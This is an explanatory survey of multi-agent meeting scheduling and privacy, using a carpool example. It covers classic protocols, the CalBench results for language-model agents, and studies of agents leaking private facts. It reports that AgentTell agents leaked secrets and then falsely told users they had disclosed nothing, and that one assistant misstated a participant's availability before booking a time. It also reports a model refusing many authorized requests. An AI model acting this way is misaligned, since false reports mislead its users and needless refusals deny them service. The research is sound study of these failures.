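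VPS = Σₖ |bₖ − 0.5|

Here bₖ is the probability an observer assigns to slot k being free. In the carpool, it can stand for the probability that time k is acceptable to a family. Before the negotiation, family 1 does not know what family 2 can accept, so every bₖ is 0.5 and the sum is zero. Each answer moves one bₖ to 0 or 1, which adds 0.5 to the sum. A family's loss is therefore 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 once the other family learns all three of its answers.

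With this formula, the three protocols can be compared on the version of the carpool in which family 2 values 7:30 at 1:

| Protocol | Time chosen | Total value | Family 2's privacy loss to family 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMAP | 7:45 | 15 | 1.5 |
| DSM with two offers | 7:45 or 7:30 | 15 or 13 | 1.0 |
| SD-MAP | 7:30 | 13 | 0.5 |

In this example, better plans mean less privacy. But the formula considers only whether a time is acceptable, so the result is 1.5 even if family 2 just answers yes three times instead of sending its exact valuations. It also gives every slot and every observer the same weight. Farhadi and Jennings point out that an employee might want to hide a Thursday absence from the boss but tell colleagues about it so they will help move the meeting. Their measure compares what each observer believes with what the person would like that observer to believe.

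The choice of formula can change the result completely. Suppose valuations are whole numbers from 0 to 10, so a family could have any of 11³ = 1,331 possible rows. Family 1 then learns that family 2 rejects 7:30 and accepts the other two times, as in the original table. That leaves 1 × 10 × 10 = 100 possible rows. Three of the measures that Maheswaran and colleagues compared, each scaled from 0% to 100%, give very different losses:

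| Measure of privacy | Privacy lost |
|---|---|
| Number of rows still possible | 93% |
| Logarithm of that number | 36% |
| Chance that a random guess at the row is wrong | 1% |

All three are reasonable. The first reflects how many possibilities family 1 has ruled out, and the last reflects how far it is from knowing the exact numbers. A claim that a protocol "loses 36% of privacy" means little without the formula.

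### Does it help to have no central agent?

Distributed protocols could reveal more private information than a central scheduler, although researchers often justified them as protecting privacy because nobody had to hand over a whole calendar. Maheswaran and colleagues compared the two approaches using three simulated agents with two meetings to arrange. Each agent could reveal its valuations to the two others, so there were six possible privacy losses. When two agents sent everything to the third, two of the six losses occurred, for an average loss of one-third. In a distributed algorithm called OptAPO, each agent begins by exchanging information with the agents to which a shared score links it directly. That exchange caused at least four of the six losses, for an average of two-thirds or more. SynchBB, another distributed algorithm, also lost more privacy than the central method on five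 of six measures.

Greenstadt and colleagues then tested newer algorithms on seven simulated scenarios with three or four agents, and got more encouraging results. Two of the leading algorithms, Adopt and DPOP, lost less than half as much privacy as a central scheduler by the main measure. (A version of this work appeared as *Analysis of Privacy Loss in Distributed Constraint Optimization* (Greenstadt, Pearce and Tambe, 2006).)

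DPOP preserves privacy by adding up valuations as they pass along a chain of agents. In the original carpool, family 3's agent might send its valuations, 2, 5 and 8, to family 2's agent, which adds its own and passes on 2, 11 and 11. Family 1's agent adds its own, gets totals of 12, 15 and 11, and sends the decision back down the chain. The answer is the same as IMAP's, but family 1's agent has seen only sums. It can tell that 7:30 is worth 2 to the other two families together, but not whether they value it at 0 and 2, 1 and 1, or 2 and 0.

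But the families lose very different amounts of privacy. Family 3 has told family 2 everything, while family 1 has revealed only the final choice. Greenstadt and colleagues also found, in every scenario they checked, that the agent at the top of the chain lost no privacy and the agent at the bottom lost the most. The families could take turns at the bottom, but each would still reveal its full valuations on its turn.

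The privacy advantage also depended on how hard the agents tried to infer each other's valuations. The main results assumed fairly simple inferences. When the researchers instead checked every combination of valuations that could have produced DPOP's messages, its privacy loss was similar to a central scheduler's or worse. That check took several days of computing in 2005, which would have deterred most colleagues from trying it then but is weak protection now.

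Adopt has a different advantage because its agents send messages without waiting for each other, so a recipient often can't tell whose numbers a total includes. In one scenario with three agents, the average privacy loss was 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it rose to 0.28 when the agents knew who had contributed to each message. Maheswaran, Pearce and colleagues (2006), in *Privacy Loss in Distributed Constraint Reasoning*, similarly concluded from their own experiments that decentralization alone doesn't protect privacy better, and that agents also need to be uncertain about how the others' plans are connected. Three neighbours arranging one carpool have little of that uncertainty, because they all know who is involved.

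These averages also treat six small leaks to different people as equal to one large leak to one person. A central scheduler learns everything about everyone, so when Greenstadt and colleagues counted only what the best-informed agent had learned, all the distributed algorithms did better than the central one. A family that trusts one neighbour completely may therefore prefer IMAP, while a family that fears any one neighbour knowing too much may prefer a chain.

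Encryption can hide the agents' messages, though Greenstadt and colleagues note that it may need outside servers or a lot of computing. The agreed plan still reveals information. Once the agents settle on 7:45, each family knows that the other two can manage that time, which is already a privacy loss of 0.5 by the simple formula. *Differentially Private Multi-Agent Constraint Optimization* addresses this problem by adding randomness to how the agents search for a solution. The result then reveals less about any one person's preferences, but the plans get worse as privacy increases.

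### What happened when people used a calendar agent

Most of this research used simulations in which agents already had accurate valuations and their users never interfered. One exception was PTIME, a personal calendar agent that learned its user's preferences and negotiated meeting times as part of a larger assistant called CALO. *Conflict Negotiation Among Personal Calendar Agents* (Berry, Albright and colleagues, 2006) reports on its deployment.

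PTIME's developers write that their research gave basic solutions to the fundamental problems, such as reasoning about constraints and coordinating several agents. Putting PTIME into a working system raised other problems that affected whether people would adopt it. The system had to fit into the user's existing tools and habits. A protocol that always finds a workable time is of little use to a parent who keeps the family's appointments on a paper calendar. The system also had to respect the user's authority and privacy, and cope with an environment that its designers didn't control.

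Three years later, Berry, Donneau-Golencer and colleagues (2009) published *Mixed-Initiative Negotiation*, a position paper on extending PTIME. They argued that the agent must keep the trust of both its owner and the people it negotiates with. It should explain its decisions so the owner can understand and correct them, and act alone only when it is allowed to. They expected each owner and agent to develop their own way of working together, because people manage their time differently. These lessons come from the builders' experience, not from data on how many users kept or abandoned the agent.

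Writing after several decades of such research, Renting concludes that we are still not close to a system that takes over most of the work of scheduling. Asking users too many questions defeats the purpose of the agent, but asking too few can make them distrust it and lead to worse plans. While people are still adopting agents, some will not have one, and they will answer more slowly than software does.

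He also argues that the formal models leave out much of what people do when they arrange a meeting. In his example, Alice must schedule a meeting with four colleagues, two of whom are very busy. The first slot she finds is too far off, so she shortens the meeting, which makes two earlier slots possible. Bob then offers to move another appointment if the others agree on one of those slots. Carpool families might likewise settle on 7:40, or agree to 7:30 if family 1 does the Friday driving. An ordinary DCOP can include such options only if somebody lists them in advance, but people usually think of them during the conversation.

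## How well do today's agents agree on a group plan?

An agent built on a language model can suggest a time nobody has listed as an option, such as 7:40. It can also misunderstand other agents, forget what it promised, or send many messages without settling anything. The most detailed test of how well such agents agree on a plan is CalBench, in which Zou and colleagues at Stanford University had seven language models manage the calendars of imaginary people and arrange meetings in the first half of 2026.

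### How CalBench works

Each game has five agents, and each manages a private calendar with 16 slots. Five meetings arrive one after another. Each meeting involves three of the agents, in rotation, so every agent attends three meetings.

Most slots already hold a fixed commitment or a movable errand. In 45 of the 90 tasks, moving any errand carries a penalty of 1. In the other 45, the penalty is 1, 2 or 3, depending on the errand. The agents see these penalties as 1, 10 and 100 because the models treated 1, 2 and 3 as much the same in pilot runs. Moving a previously arranged meeting carries a penalty of 1 for each person in it, which is sometimes lower than the penalty for moving an errand.

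Every task has a solution, because the software first picks a hidden set of meeting times and then builds the calendars around it. A conventional solver, given all the calendars and all five meetings, finds the best schedule, and the agents' results are scored against it. This standard is hard to meet because the agents are given each meeting only when it arrives. Even faultless agents might put the second meeting in the slot that the fourth one needs.

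Each meeting goes through four steps:

1. The three participants exchange messages for up to 15 turns. They may also write to an agent outside the meeting, for instance because an earlier meeting with it is in the way.
2. An outside agent that they have contacted may move its own copy of the earlier meeting.
3. Each participant separately submits its calendar changes, including a slot for the new meeting.
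4. The software checks the result. The meeting counts only if all three participants wrote it in the same slot and every earlier meeting still matches across its participants' calendars.

An agent's statements in step 1 don't bind it in step 3. If two agents leave the conversation with slot 4 as the plan and the third leaves with slot 12, the meeting fails. Families arranging a carpool face the same risk.

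Each team had five different models. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini played in every game. The fifth player was Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus or DeepSeek V4 Pro. A model's score therefore depends partly on its teammates, which probably makes the models look more alike than they are.

### Meetings made and costs paid

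When all errands cost the same, the models scheduled between 77% and 93% of their meetings, with Qwen 3.6 Plus at the top. When costs varied, the range was 77% to 84%. The table shows the results with varied costs:

| Model | Meetings scheduled | Avoidable cost | Unevenness | Messages per meeting | Privacy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84% | 0.38 | 0.96 | 3.2 | 15.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84% | 0.43 | 0.91 | 3.5 | 12.9 |
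| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 0.36 | 0.75 | 3.4 | 8.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 79% | 0.53 | 0.66 | 3.8 | 8.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 0.59 | 0.72 | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0.24 | 0.63 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 77% | 1.49 | 1.38 | 3.4 | 4.6 |

To see what the cost and unevenness columns measure, suppose the three carpool families want to meet and only Tuesday and Wednesday are left. On Tuesday, family 2 would have to move a dentist's appointment, at a cost of 3. On Wednesday, family 3 would have to move a grocery delivery, at a cost of 1. The agents settle on Tuesday, even though Wednesday has the lower cost.

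Family 2's cost is 3 but would have been 0 under the best schedule, so its avoidable cost is 3. Family 3's cost is 0 instead of 1, a difference of −1, which appears as 0 in the avoidable-cost column. Family 1's difference is 0. Unevenness is each family's distance from the average difference, which is (0 + 3 − 1) / 3, or about 0.67. That distance is 2.33 for family 2, 1.67 for family 3 and 0.67 for family 1.

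This measure doesn't show whether the best plan was fair to begin with. A low score means only that the agents spread their mistakes evenly. If they chose Wednesday every week and family 3 gave way every time, everyone would still score a perfect zero, because the best plan also puts the burden on family 3.

A success rate of about 80% per meeting leaves many users with at least one failure. Zou and colleagues looked at 630 cases, each consisting of one agent in one game, and the agent got all three of its meetings in 358 of them (57%). In about a quarter of those 358 cases, the agent's schedule was still worse than the best one possible.

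An earlier set of 504 games, in which all five agents ran on the same model, partly shows why meetings fail. The most common coordination failure, with 74 instances, was an agent moving an earlier meeting without arranging the change with the other participants. In 37 failed meetings, the participants had written down different slots. Such errors can spread, as in one game among Qwen agents where a single displaced meeting caused three rounds in a row to fail.

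Sending more messages did not reliably lower avoidable cost. With uniform costs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent the most messages, but DeepSeek V4 Pro had the lowest avoidable cost. Qwen 3.6 Plus sent the fewest messages and had more than twice DeepSeek's avoidable cost. Speaking first made no clear difference to avoidable cost, but agents that spoke first revealed about a quarter more about their calendars than agents that spoke later, probably because the first speaker has to name some slots before hearing anyone else's.

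### Agents that keep quiet about their costs

GPT-5.4 Mini revealed little and had by far the highest avoidable cost and the most uneven burdens. To find out why, Zou and colleagues searched the messages for certain kinds of statements. GPT-5.4 Mini proposed slots about as often as the other models and reported its availability at least as often, but it mentioned its own costs or constraints in only 6.3% of cases, compared with 29.2% for the others.

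In the example above, family 2's agent would have said that it could do Tuesday or Wednesday. That is true, but it leaves out that the family has a dentist's appointment on Tuesday afternoon and nothing on Wednesday, so the other agents have no reason to avoid Tuesday. The avoidable-cost column records the cost to each agent's own user, so GPT-5.4 Mini hurt the people it was supposed to be looking after by withholding this kind of information.

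The instructions may have encouraged this, because they forbade agents to share their cost figures and told them to describe difficulty only in words. That could easily have led a cautious model to avoid the subject, even though the rules allowed statements like "Tuesday would be hard for us." The count is also rough, since the search found only about 63% of the cost statements in a hand-checked sample, but that error is too small to explain a gap of more than four to one.

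Llama 4 Maverick's results show that privacy and even burdens need not conflict. With varied costs, it revealed the least information of the seven models and had the lowest avoidable cost and the most even burdens. It scheduled no more meetings than GPT-5.4 Mini, so a difference in success rates can't explain the gap between them. Llama's lead is uncertain, however, because it rests on 45 games, and with uniform costs its avoidable cost tied for the highest.

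Among the six models other than GPT-5.4 Mini, too, those that revealed more tended to have less even burdens. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 revealed the most and had the least even burdens of the six. A few words about which slots are difficult may help the group more than a long list of free times, though seven models are too few to establish that. If it is true, it would suit families well, because saying "Tuesday would be hard" reveals much less than sharing a calendar.

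The privacy figures in the table are best read as minimums, because they depend on how well models can report what they have learned. After each round, every agent reported how its beliefs had changed about whether each slot in the others' calendars was taken. The score counts only changes in the right direction, measured in slots, and subtracts five slots per game for the information that any scheduling needs. When Gemini 3.1 Pro read the messages as an outside judge, it found about 2.6 times as much correct information in them as the agents had reported, before the five-slot subtraction.

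### How the older protocols did

Zou and colleagues ran the fixed protocols on the same 90 tasks. IMAP, in which everyone sends all their costs to one initiator, scheduled every meeting with two messages per participant. DSM, in which the initiator offers slots and the others score them, appeared in two versions, one that offered many slots and one that offered few. With varied costs, the results were:

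| Protocol | Meetings scheduled | Avoidable cost | Unevenness | Messages per meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMAP | 100% | 0.32 | 0.67 | 2.0 |
| DSM, many offers | 99% | 0.46 | 0.82 | 2.8 |
| SD-MAP (yes or no to one slot at a time) | 63% | 3.64 | 1.38 | 7.3 |
| DSM, few offers | 49% | 2.08 | 1.87 | 4.4 |

A few lines of conventional code thus beat every language model at getting meetings into calendars. When the models did agree, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro had nearly as little avoidable cost as IMAP, and Llama had less. But that column leaves out failed meetings, so a team that fails at the difficult ones looks better than it should. The models mainly had trouble reaching the same answer and then carrying it out.

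IMAP's agents were also allowed to share exact costs, which the models' instructions didn't allow. Some of IMAP's advantage therefore comes from sharing them, and we don't know how well the models would have done if they could have shared them too.

For families who want to keep those numbers private, the relevant comparison is with the two protocols designed to reveal little, SD-MAP and DSM with few offers. They scheduled 46% to 63% of meetings across the two cost settings, and every language model scheduled more. The models also revealed more private information, but it is hard to say how much more. VPS, the measure of privacy loss, is calculated from the fixed meaning of each message for the protocols and from the agents' reported beliefs for the models, so IMAP's 12.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's 12.9 are not directly comparable.

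The outside judge read the messages from both kinds of agent, so its ratings allow a rough comparison. By its ratings, beliefs shifted nearly six times as much when language models talked as when DSM made few offers. Even this comparison is uncertain, because the judge was better suited to ordinary sentences than to DSM's coded scores.

All of these results assume that agents tell the truth, though a family could sway IMAP's choice by exaggerating its costs. In a conversation, the others could at least ask the family to explain those costs, but CalBench leaves the study of lying to future work.

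### Direct talk and an agent in the middle

In CalBench, agents speak in turn and must stop after 15 rounds. Ordinary messaging tools don't have these rules. In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (Chugh, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a team at the University of Washington gave a simpler task to agents on OpenClaw, a widely used personal-agent system. The agents had to schedule a half-hour meeting between a fictional professor and several teaching assistants, which one agent could do alone if it had everybody's calendar.

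The tests compared three ways of communicating. In the first, agents sent private messages and handled each conversation separately, so the professor's agent could not see what one assistant had told it while it was writing to another. In the second, they still sent private messages, but each agent kept all its conversations in a single memory. In the third, everyone wrote in a group chat. With five teaching assistants and ten runs of each version, the results were:

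| How agents communicate | Success, all GPT-5.4 | Messages | Success, with one Claude Opus 4.8 agent | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private messages, separate memories | 30% | 242 | 0% | 126 |
| Private messages, one memory per agent | 50% | 237 | 90% | 204 |
| Group chat | 60% | 10 | 80% | 46 |

In the last two columns, the professor's agent usually ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and the others on GPT-5.4. The Claude agent tended to ask everyone for their availability before choosing a time. This failed in every run with separate memories, because the agent could never put the answers together, but succeeded in nine out of ten runs with one memory. When the professor's agent ran on GPT-5.4, it more often proposed a time first, which worked well only when everyone could make it.

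In the private-message runs with one memory, the teaching assistants' agents never wrote to each other, although they could have. They left everything to the professor's agent, which became a central coordinator without anybody appointing it. That is natural enough for a professor and her assistants, but three households have no obvious person to defer to.

Many of the messages achieved nothing. Two GPT-5.4 agents, one for a student and one for the professor, exchanged an average of 162 messages when arranging a single meeting, because they kept thanking and acknowledging each other after booking it. In the group chat, the problem was timing. Suppose family 1's agent proposes Tuesday, family 2's accepts and family 3's asks for Wednesday. Family 2's agent switches to Wednesday while family 1's is still replying to its first answer. Family 1's agent then announces Wednesday just as family 3's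 gives up and accepts Tuesday, so the agents still disagree even though each is trying to help.

Putting the information in one place removes much of this difficulty. *Silo-Bench* (2026) divides the information for a problem among several language-model agents and compares their success rate with that of one agent that has all of it. The loss is the team's percentage drop in success rate relative to the single agent's, so a drop from 80% to 60% is a loss of 25%. Pairs lost between 15% and 49%, and teams of 50 lost 80% or more on the two harder kinds of task. The agents had often collected nearly all the information they needed but still combined it incorrectly.

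Part of the trouble may be that agents don't show how sure they are. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026), which gives agents different views of the same maze, suggests that agents may need to recognize their own uncertainty and interpret that of others to make good joint decisions. An agent that has just asked its family and one that is guessing would both write "7:45 works for us", but the group should rely more on the one that asked.

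### One assistant for everybody

If families gave all their information to a shared assistant, it would have no other agents to misunderstand, but it would still have to listen to several people. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models in this role. In each of 216 scenarios, the assistant had to find a meeting time that suited every required attendee. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, played the users. In half of the scenarios, the users gave their availability at the start, and in the other half the assistant had to ask for some of it.

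The best model, the open-weight GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu, succeeded in 80% of cases. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 69% and 68%, and two older Llama models in only 23%. GLM-5.3's success rate fell from 85% to 75% when it had to ask for information. Groups ranged from 2 to 20 people, and larger groups succeeded less often and took more turns.

In one failure, an assistant running on Llama 3 70B proposed Wednesday at 10:30 to six people. One of them, Rupert, replied that he had critical system maintenance then and could only meet at 11:00 or 14:00 that day. The assistant told Rupert that 10:30 worked for him too and booked it.

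Yang and colleagues then had a single organizer answer for everybody from the participants' calendars, keeping the calendars and required attendees the same. Success rose by 15 to 32 percentage points in all four models. With all availability given at the start, GPT-5.2 went from 63% to 94%. So the models could handle the scheduling itself fairly well but struggled to follow several people at once. The organizer may also have been easier to deal with, since it did not haggle as the simulated users did. A shared assistant for the carpool might therefore do better if it first turned each family's messages into a simple table, confirmed the table with that family, and planned from the tables alone.

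A shared assistant would also have to remember who may know what. In a separate test, the assistant guarded information that only some users were allowed to see, while the others pressed it for access. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score, the share of unauthorized users who learned nothing, fell from 99.7% in the first round to 91.1% by the tenth. GPT-5.6 Sol hardly ever leaked information, but it fulfilled only 60% of authorized users' requests. An assistant that behaved like Sonnet 5 might eventually tell family 1 why family 3 wants a late start, and one that behaved like Sol might refuse to tell family 3 what that family had agreed to.

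We can't tell from these percentages whether a shared assistant does better than separate agents. GLM-5.3's 80% can't be compared directly with the similar CalBench scores, because the two tests use different calendars, models and definitions of success. Scores on Yang and colleagues' test, Muses-Bench, also depend on which model plays the users. When they replaced DeepSeek-V3 with the weaker GPT-4o mini, success fell by 3 to 28 points even though the assistant stayed the same. Comparisons within a single study are fairer, and they favour having one agent that holds all the facts. Families would have to weigh that advantage against trusting the agent with those facts.

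### Putting rules around the conversation

Several research groups have tried to keep free conversation between agents while adding some of the order of fixed protocols. *LLM-X* (2026) checks each message between personal agents and delivers it only if it has a valid form and complies with the system's policies. In test negotiations with 5, 9 and 12 agents, where one agent announced a task and others bid for it, the system ran steadily for up to 12 hours. The tests also showed a trade-off between the policies and performance.

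*MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026) proposes a fuller set of rules for agents that answer to different people. An agent must announce each action before taking it. If two announcements overlap, a coordinating program sends a conflict report that names the parties and the item in dispute. The agents can accept the report, dispute it or pass it to an arbiter. If they don't resolve the conflict in time, the program blocks further changes to the disputed item.

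In their family example, three agents, all running on Claude, plan a five-day trip for Dad, Mom and Kid. Dad's agent claims days 2 and 3 for camping, and Mom's claims day 2 for a small hotel at $220. The program reports the overlap, and the agents negotiate in ordinary language. Kid's agent points out that the family camped last year and that one fancy night would be nice. They settle on the hotel for day 2 and camping for day 3, and the program saves the whole itinerary at once so that nobody can act on only part of it.

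This shows that the messages can support a family negotiation from start to finish, but little else. The family is fictional and its members have no assigned valuations, so we can't tell whether another plan would have suited them better. There is also no version without MPAC for comparison. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that language models vary from run to run, and that they have not compared their system with existing frameworks. Their main measurement, a 4.8-fold speedup, comes from one run of a code-review task in which agents worked in parallel instead of one after another.

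MPAC's conflict detection also suits some plans better than others. MPAC looks for two agents claiming the same thing, such as day 2 or the food budget. In the carpool, all three families have a claim on the pickup time, so it would report a conflict immediately and leave the agents to resolve it. An arbiter could decide for them only if the families had agreed on one beforehand.

Chugh and colleagues would go further and have agents agree on a contract before important tasks. For a meeting, it would specify who may speak next, how many people are enough to go ahead, who may postpone, and when to stop talking. They also propose ready-made group operations. In one, a facilitator collects an answer from every participant, picks a time and sends the result to all of them. This is very close to IMAP, so they seem to have arrived at much the same remedy for modern agents as earlier scheduling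 researchers did. They have not yet measured how much their proposals help.

### What conversation can add

CalBench suited the fixed protocols because it listed every possible slot and expressed every penalty as a number. The calendars did contain reasons, such as an intake session at an eating disorder clinic, but the best schedule never depended on them. Three families choosing between 7:30, 7:45 and 8:00 are in much the same position. If they trust one agent with their numerical ratings of each time, they have little to gain from having their agents discuss the choice.

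Conversation is useful when someone wants an option that a form, such as a list of four dates, doesn't include. The 2026 version of *DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues), a study of AI help with social coordination that first appeared in 2025, describes an agent that helps one person organize a seminar series. The agent tracks replies, proposes next steps and drafts emails. In the paper's illustration, a professor answers an invitation by asking whether she can speak over Zoom. The organizer's rules don't mention Zoom, so the agent stops and asks him. He allows it, and the agent saves his answer as a rule for future speakers who ask.

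Ten people tried the system in a laboratory over two days, with simulated speakers, and three organizers used it for real events. Over time, participants grew more comfortable handing work to the agent and relied on it more, but they still wanted to decide unusual cases and actions that depended on context. Only the organizers' side had an agent, so the study shows much more about an organizer's trust in an agent than about how several agents would bargain.

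The agents could alternate between the two approaches. Suppose family 1's agent mentions that its parent could drive every Friday on the way to work if the car left at 7:30, but not at 7:45. The extra driving would lower family 1's score by one point and raise each of the other families' scores by three. The agents add "7:30, with family 1 driving on Fridays" to the list, then stop talking and submit scores for all four options. Family 1 gives the new option 9, family 2 gives it 3 and family 3 gives it 5. The total is 17, which beats the 15 for 7:45.

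Here the agents find options by talking and choose one by arithmetic, so no agent has to keep track of who conceded what in a long exchange. CalBench could test this fairly easily by letting its agents talk first and then send their costs to an initiator, as agents do in IMAP. The published comparison is between language models that only talk and protocols that only exchange codes.

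## How much do agents reveal about their users, and what limits it?

Conversation helps agents find plans that nobody has listed, but any explanation can give away something private. Suppose a parent in family 2 visits a clinic every Thursday morning and can't drive the carpool that day. The parent has told the school, so staff know who to ring if the child falls ill. The other families don't know about the visits, and the parent would like to keep them private. Family 2's agent can see the visits in the calendar, and it writes to both the school and the other families' agents.

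Marking the visit "secret" would be too crude, because the school is allowed to know about it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity* is a better guide. It holds that people keep their privacy when information flows according to the norms of the setting in which they shared it. Whether a flow follows those norms depends on the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared. The parent told the school about the clinic in confidence, for the child's sake. If the agent sends the same sentence to family 1, only the recipient has changed, but the message now breaks those terms.

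The other families need to know who can drive on which days, and they might be entitled to know more. If the treatment also made the parent unsafe to drive on Fridays, the other families' children would be at risk. People disagree about how much should be shared. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to judge which facts suit which recipients from three standpoints (strict, pragmatic and unconcerned), then combined the answers. An agent that works for one family can ask that family what it is willing to share.

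### Three ways to leak a clinic visit

If family 1's agent asks why family 2 can't drive on Thursdays, family 2's agent could leak the visit by:

- stating it: "She has a clinic appointment every Thursday";
- hinting at it: "Thursdays are difficult for health reasons";
- letting others infer it, by explaining that Monday clashes with work and Wednesday with swimming, but declining to explain Thursday.

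The refusal is revealing only because the agent answers the other questions. Say family 1 initially puts the chance of a health reason at 10%. It also knows that the agent declines to explain 90% of health reasons but only 10% of other reasons. By Bayes' rule, after a refusal:

P(health | refusal) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.5

One refusal has raised the chance from 10% to 50%. If the agent never gave reasons for anything, a refusal would be equally likely in both cases, and the chance would stay at 10%. (VPS would miss this leak if it tracked only which slots are free.)

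An agent's choices can leak information too. In *AgentTell*, Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had agents read a private fact on one website and then carry out a task on another. They told the agents not to give any website the user's personal details. In one task, the agent learned that its user was an officer of a trade union, then signed the user up for a community event. It could register through the union or without naming any organization, and both routes worked equally well. Agents that had read about the user's affiliation registered through the union in 90% of sessions.

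Across six models and 20 kinds of secret, agents that knew a secret revealed it through their choices in 61% of sessions. In about a third of those sessions, the agent then wrongly told the user that it had disclosed nothing. An agent could leak a secret in the same way on a carpool sign-up form that offered "work", "medical appointment" and "unavailable" as reasons, by selecting "medical appointment".

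An agent's refusals can be just as revealing. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that had to tidy a list of true and false entries about someone. The agents revealed which entries were true by refusing to delete them.

*When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026), by contrast, confirmed no case in which a language model worked out a secret from messages that didn't disclose it. The study tried 2,954 single cases and nearly 173,000 pairs of agents whose knowledge was pooled, and every apparent success was checked by hand. Agents' choices may therefore reveal more than their harmless messages do, though AgentTell made secrets easy to infer from choices by giving each secret its own option. Neither study tested agents that plan for the same households for weeks, as they would for a carpool.

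### Negotiating with something to hide

*MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in 200 simulated negotiations over matters such as budgets and university admissions. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the scenarios and people revised them. Each negotiation had three to seven agents, each with some facts it could share and some it should protect. The agents could write to one another or to the whole group for up to ten rounds, and they succeeded only if all accepted the same proposal.

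In half of the tests, the instructions listed the private facts and the penalties for revealing them. In the other half, the agents had to judge for themselves what was sensitive. GPT-5 then read each conversation and decided whether the agent had revealed a private fact fully, partly, or not at all. For example, one chairman secretly expected a donation in return for supporting a charity's project. His agent partially leaked this if it remarked that the project would help his finances.

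The table shows the percentage of private facts that leaked:

| Model | Partial, not told what was private | Full, not told | Partial, told | Full, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 25.0 | 10.1 | 20.0 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 25.2 | 10.5 | 21.5 | 10.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.0 | 11.5 | 22.0 | 10.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.0 | 11.0 | 40.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4 | 48.8 | 12.6 | 48.0 | 8.0 |

Explicit instructions halved GPT-5's full leaks but barely changed Claude's or Gemini's. Most leaks were hints, and instructions did little to stop those. The count of hints may be too high, however, because GPT-5 was given a pointed question about each secret when it looked for them. A neighbour who doesn't suspect a clinic visit might not see a hint in a remark about "getting back from town by ten".

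Withholding facts may also have made agreement harder. Proposals generally met more of the negotiation's requirements when agents leaked more. Few groups agreed. GPT-4 did best, reaching agreement in 13.5% of negotiations without explicit privacy instructions and 9.2% with them, while Claude Opus 4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick never agreed. The designers had made the private facts essential to a good solution. The carpool is easier in this respect, because the other families can plan around Thursday without knowing why family 2 is busy.

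### What agents send to other agents

Sharma and colleagues studied friendlier conversations. They took ten fictional people, each with about 147 personal facts, from CIMemories, an existing privacy test. They paired these people up for 49 tasks, such as negotiating with a landlord, which produced 4,410 two-agent dialogues. Each task called for sharing some of the facts and made others inappropriate to share. Seven open models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families took the leading role, in conversations of one or six turns.

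Longer conversations raise the risk of leaks more for some models than for others. When Qwen3 4B Thinking had no privacy instructions, the share of inappropriate facts it revealed roughly tripled, from about 1.6% in one turn to 4.9% in six. Llama 3.1 8B's leakage rose by a factor of 1.4, and Qwen3 8B's hardly changed.

Much of the leakage came early. In the six-turn conversations, most models leaked the most in the first or second turn. Ogundoyin and Ikram, who followed agents for 20 turns, found that about 60% of first disclosures came in the second and third turns. Later on, the riskiest turns were those in which someone asked the agent to confirm something. Agents disclosed the secret in 26% of these turns, compared with 1% to 3% of others. A neighbour's agent might learn about the clinic just by asking, "So Thursday is the medical appointment, right?"

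Agents also volunteer information nobody asked for. In examples from *Loyal Agents* (2026), agents leaked information when they supported a legitimate request with an extra fact. Family 2's agent might ask another family to take Thursdays and add that the clinic never finishes before ten.

Parents who saw only the agreed plan would not notice such a message. In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) recorded the messages between a coordinating agent and a worker agent, as well as the final output to the user. They ran 1,000 invented scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and business on five models between October 2025 and January 2026. At least one private fact leaked in the agents' messages in 68.8% of runs, but in the final output in only 27.2%. In 41.7% of runs, the messages contained a leak but the output contained none.

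These agents belonged to a single system, so many of the leaks never reached an outsider. The researchers counted as a leak any fact an agent passed on that the task didn't need. Messages between families' agents go from one household to another, so the same oversharing would do more harm there.

The 68.8% is also a share of runs, whereas Sharma and colleagues counted individual facts. A typical AgentLeak scenario had 29 private facts, and the task needed three of them. If an agent had an independent 4% chance of leaking each of the other 26, it would leak at least one in 1 − 0.96²⁶ ≈ 65% of runs. The two studies' findings may therefore be more similar than they appear from the headline numbers.

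An agent may also reveal more when it is told the recipient is software. In *The Interlocutor Effect*, the same three researchers, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), gave four models the same records and privacy rules, and changed only the description of the recipient and the format of the reply. In ordinary text, the models leaked something in 83.3% of replies to a person and 94.8% of replies to an AI agent. In JSON, a structured format that programs use, the rates were almost equal, at 82.6% and 83.1%.

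Those rates are so high because the researchers designed the requests to extract private data. With ordinary requests, the rate was 12%. The gap between people and agents was widest for medical records, where the rate rose from 59% for a person to 83% for an agent. The researchers suggest that models learn caution mainly from conversations with people.

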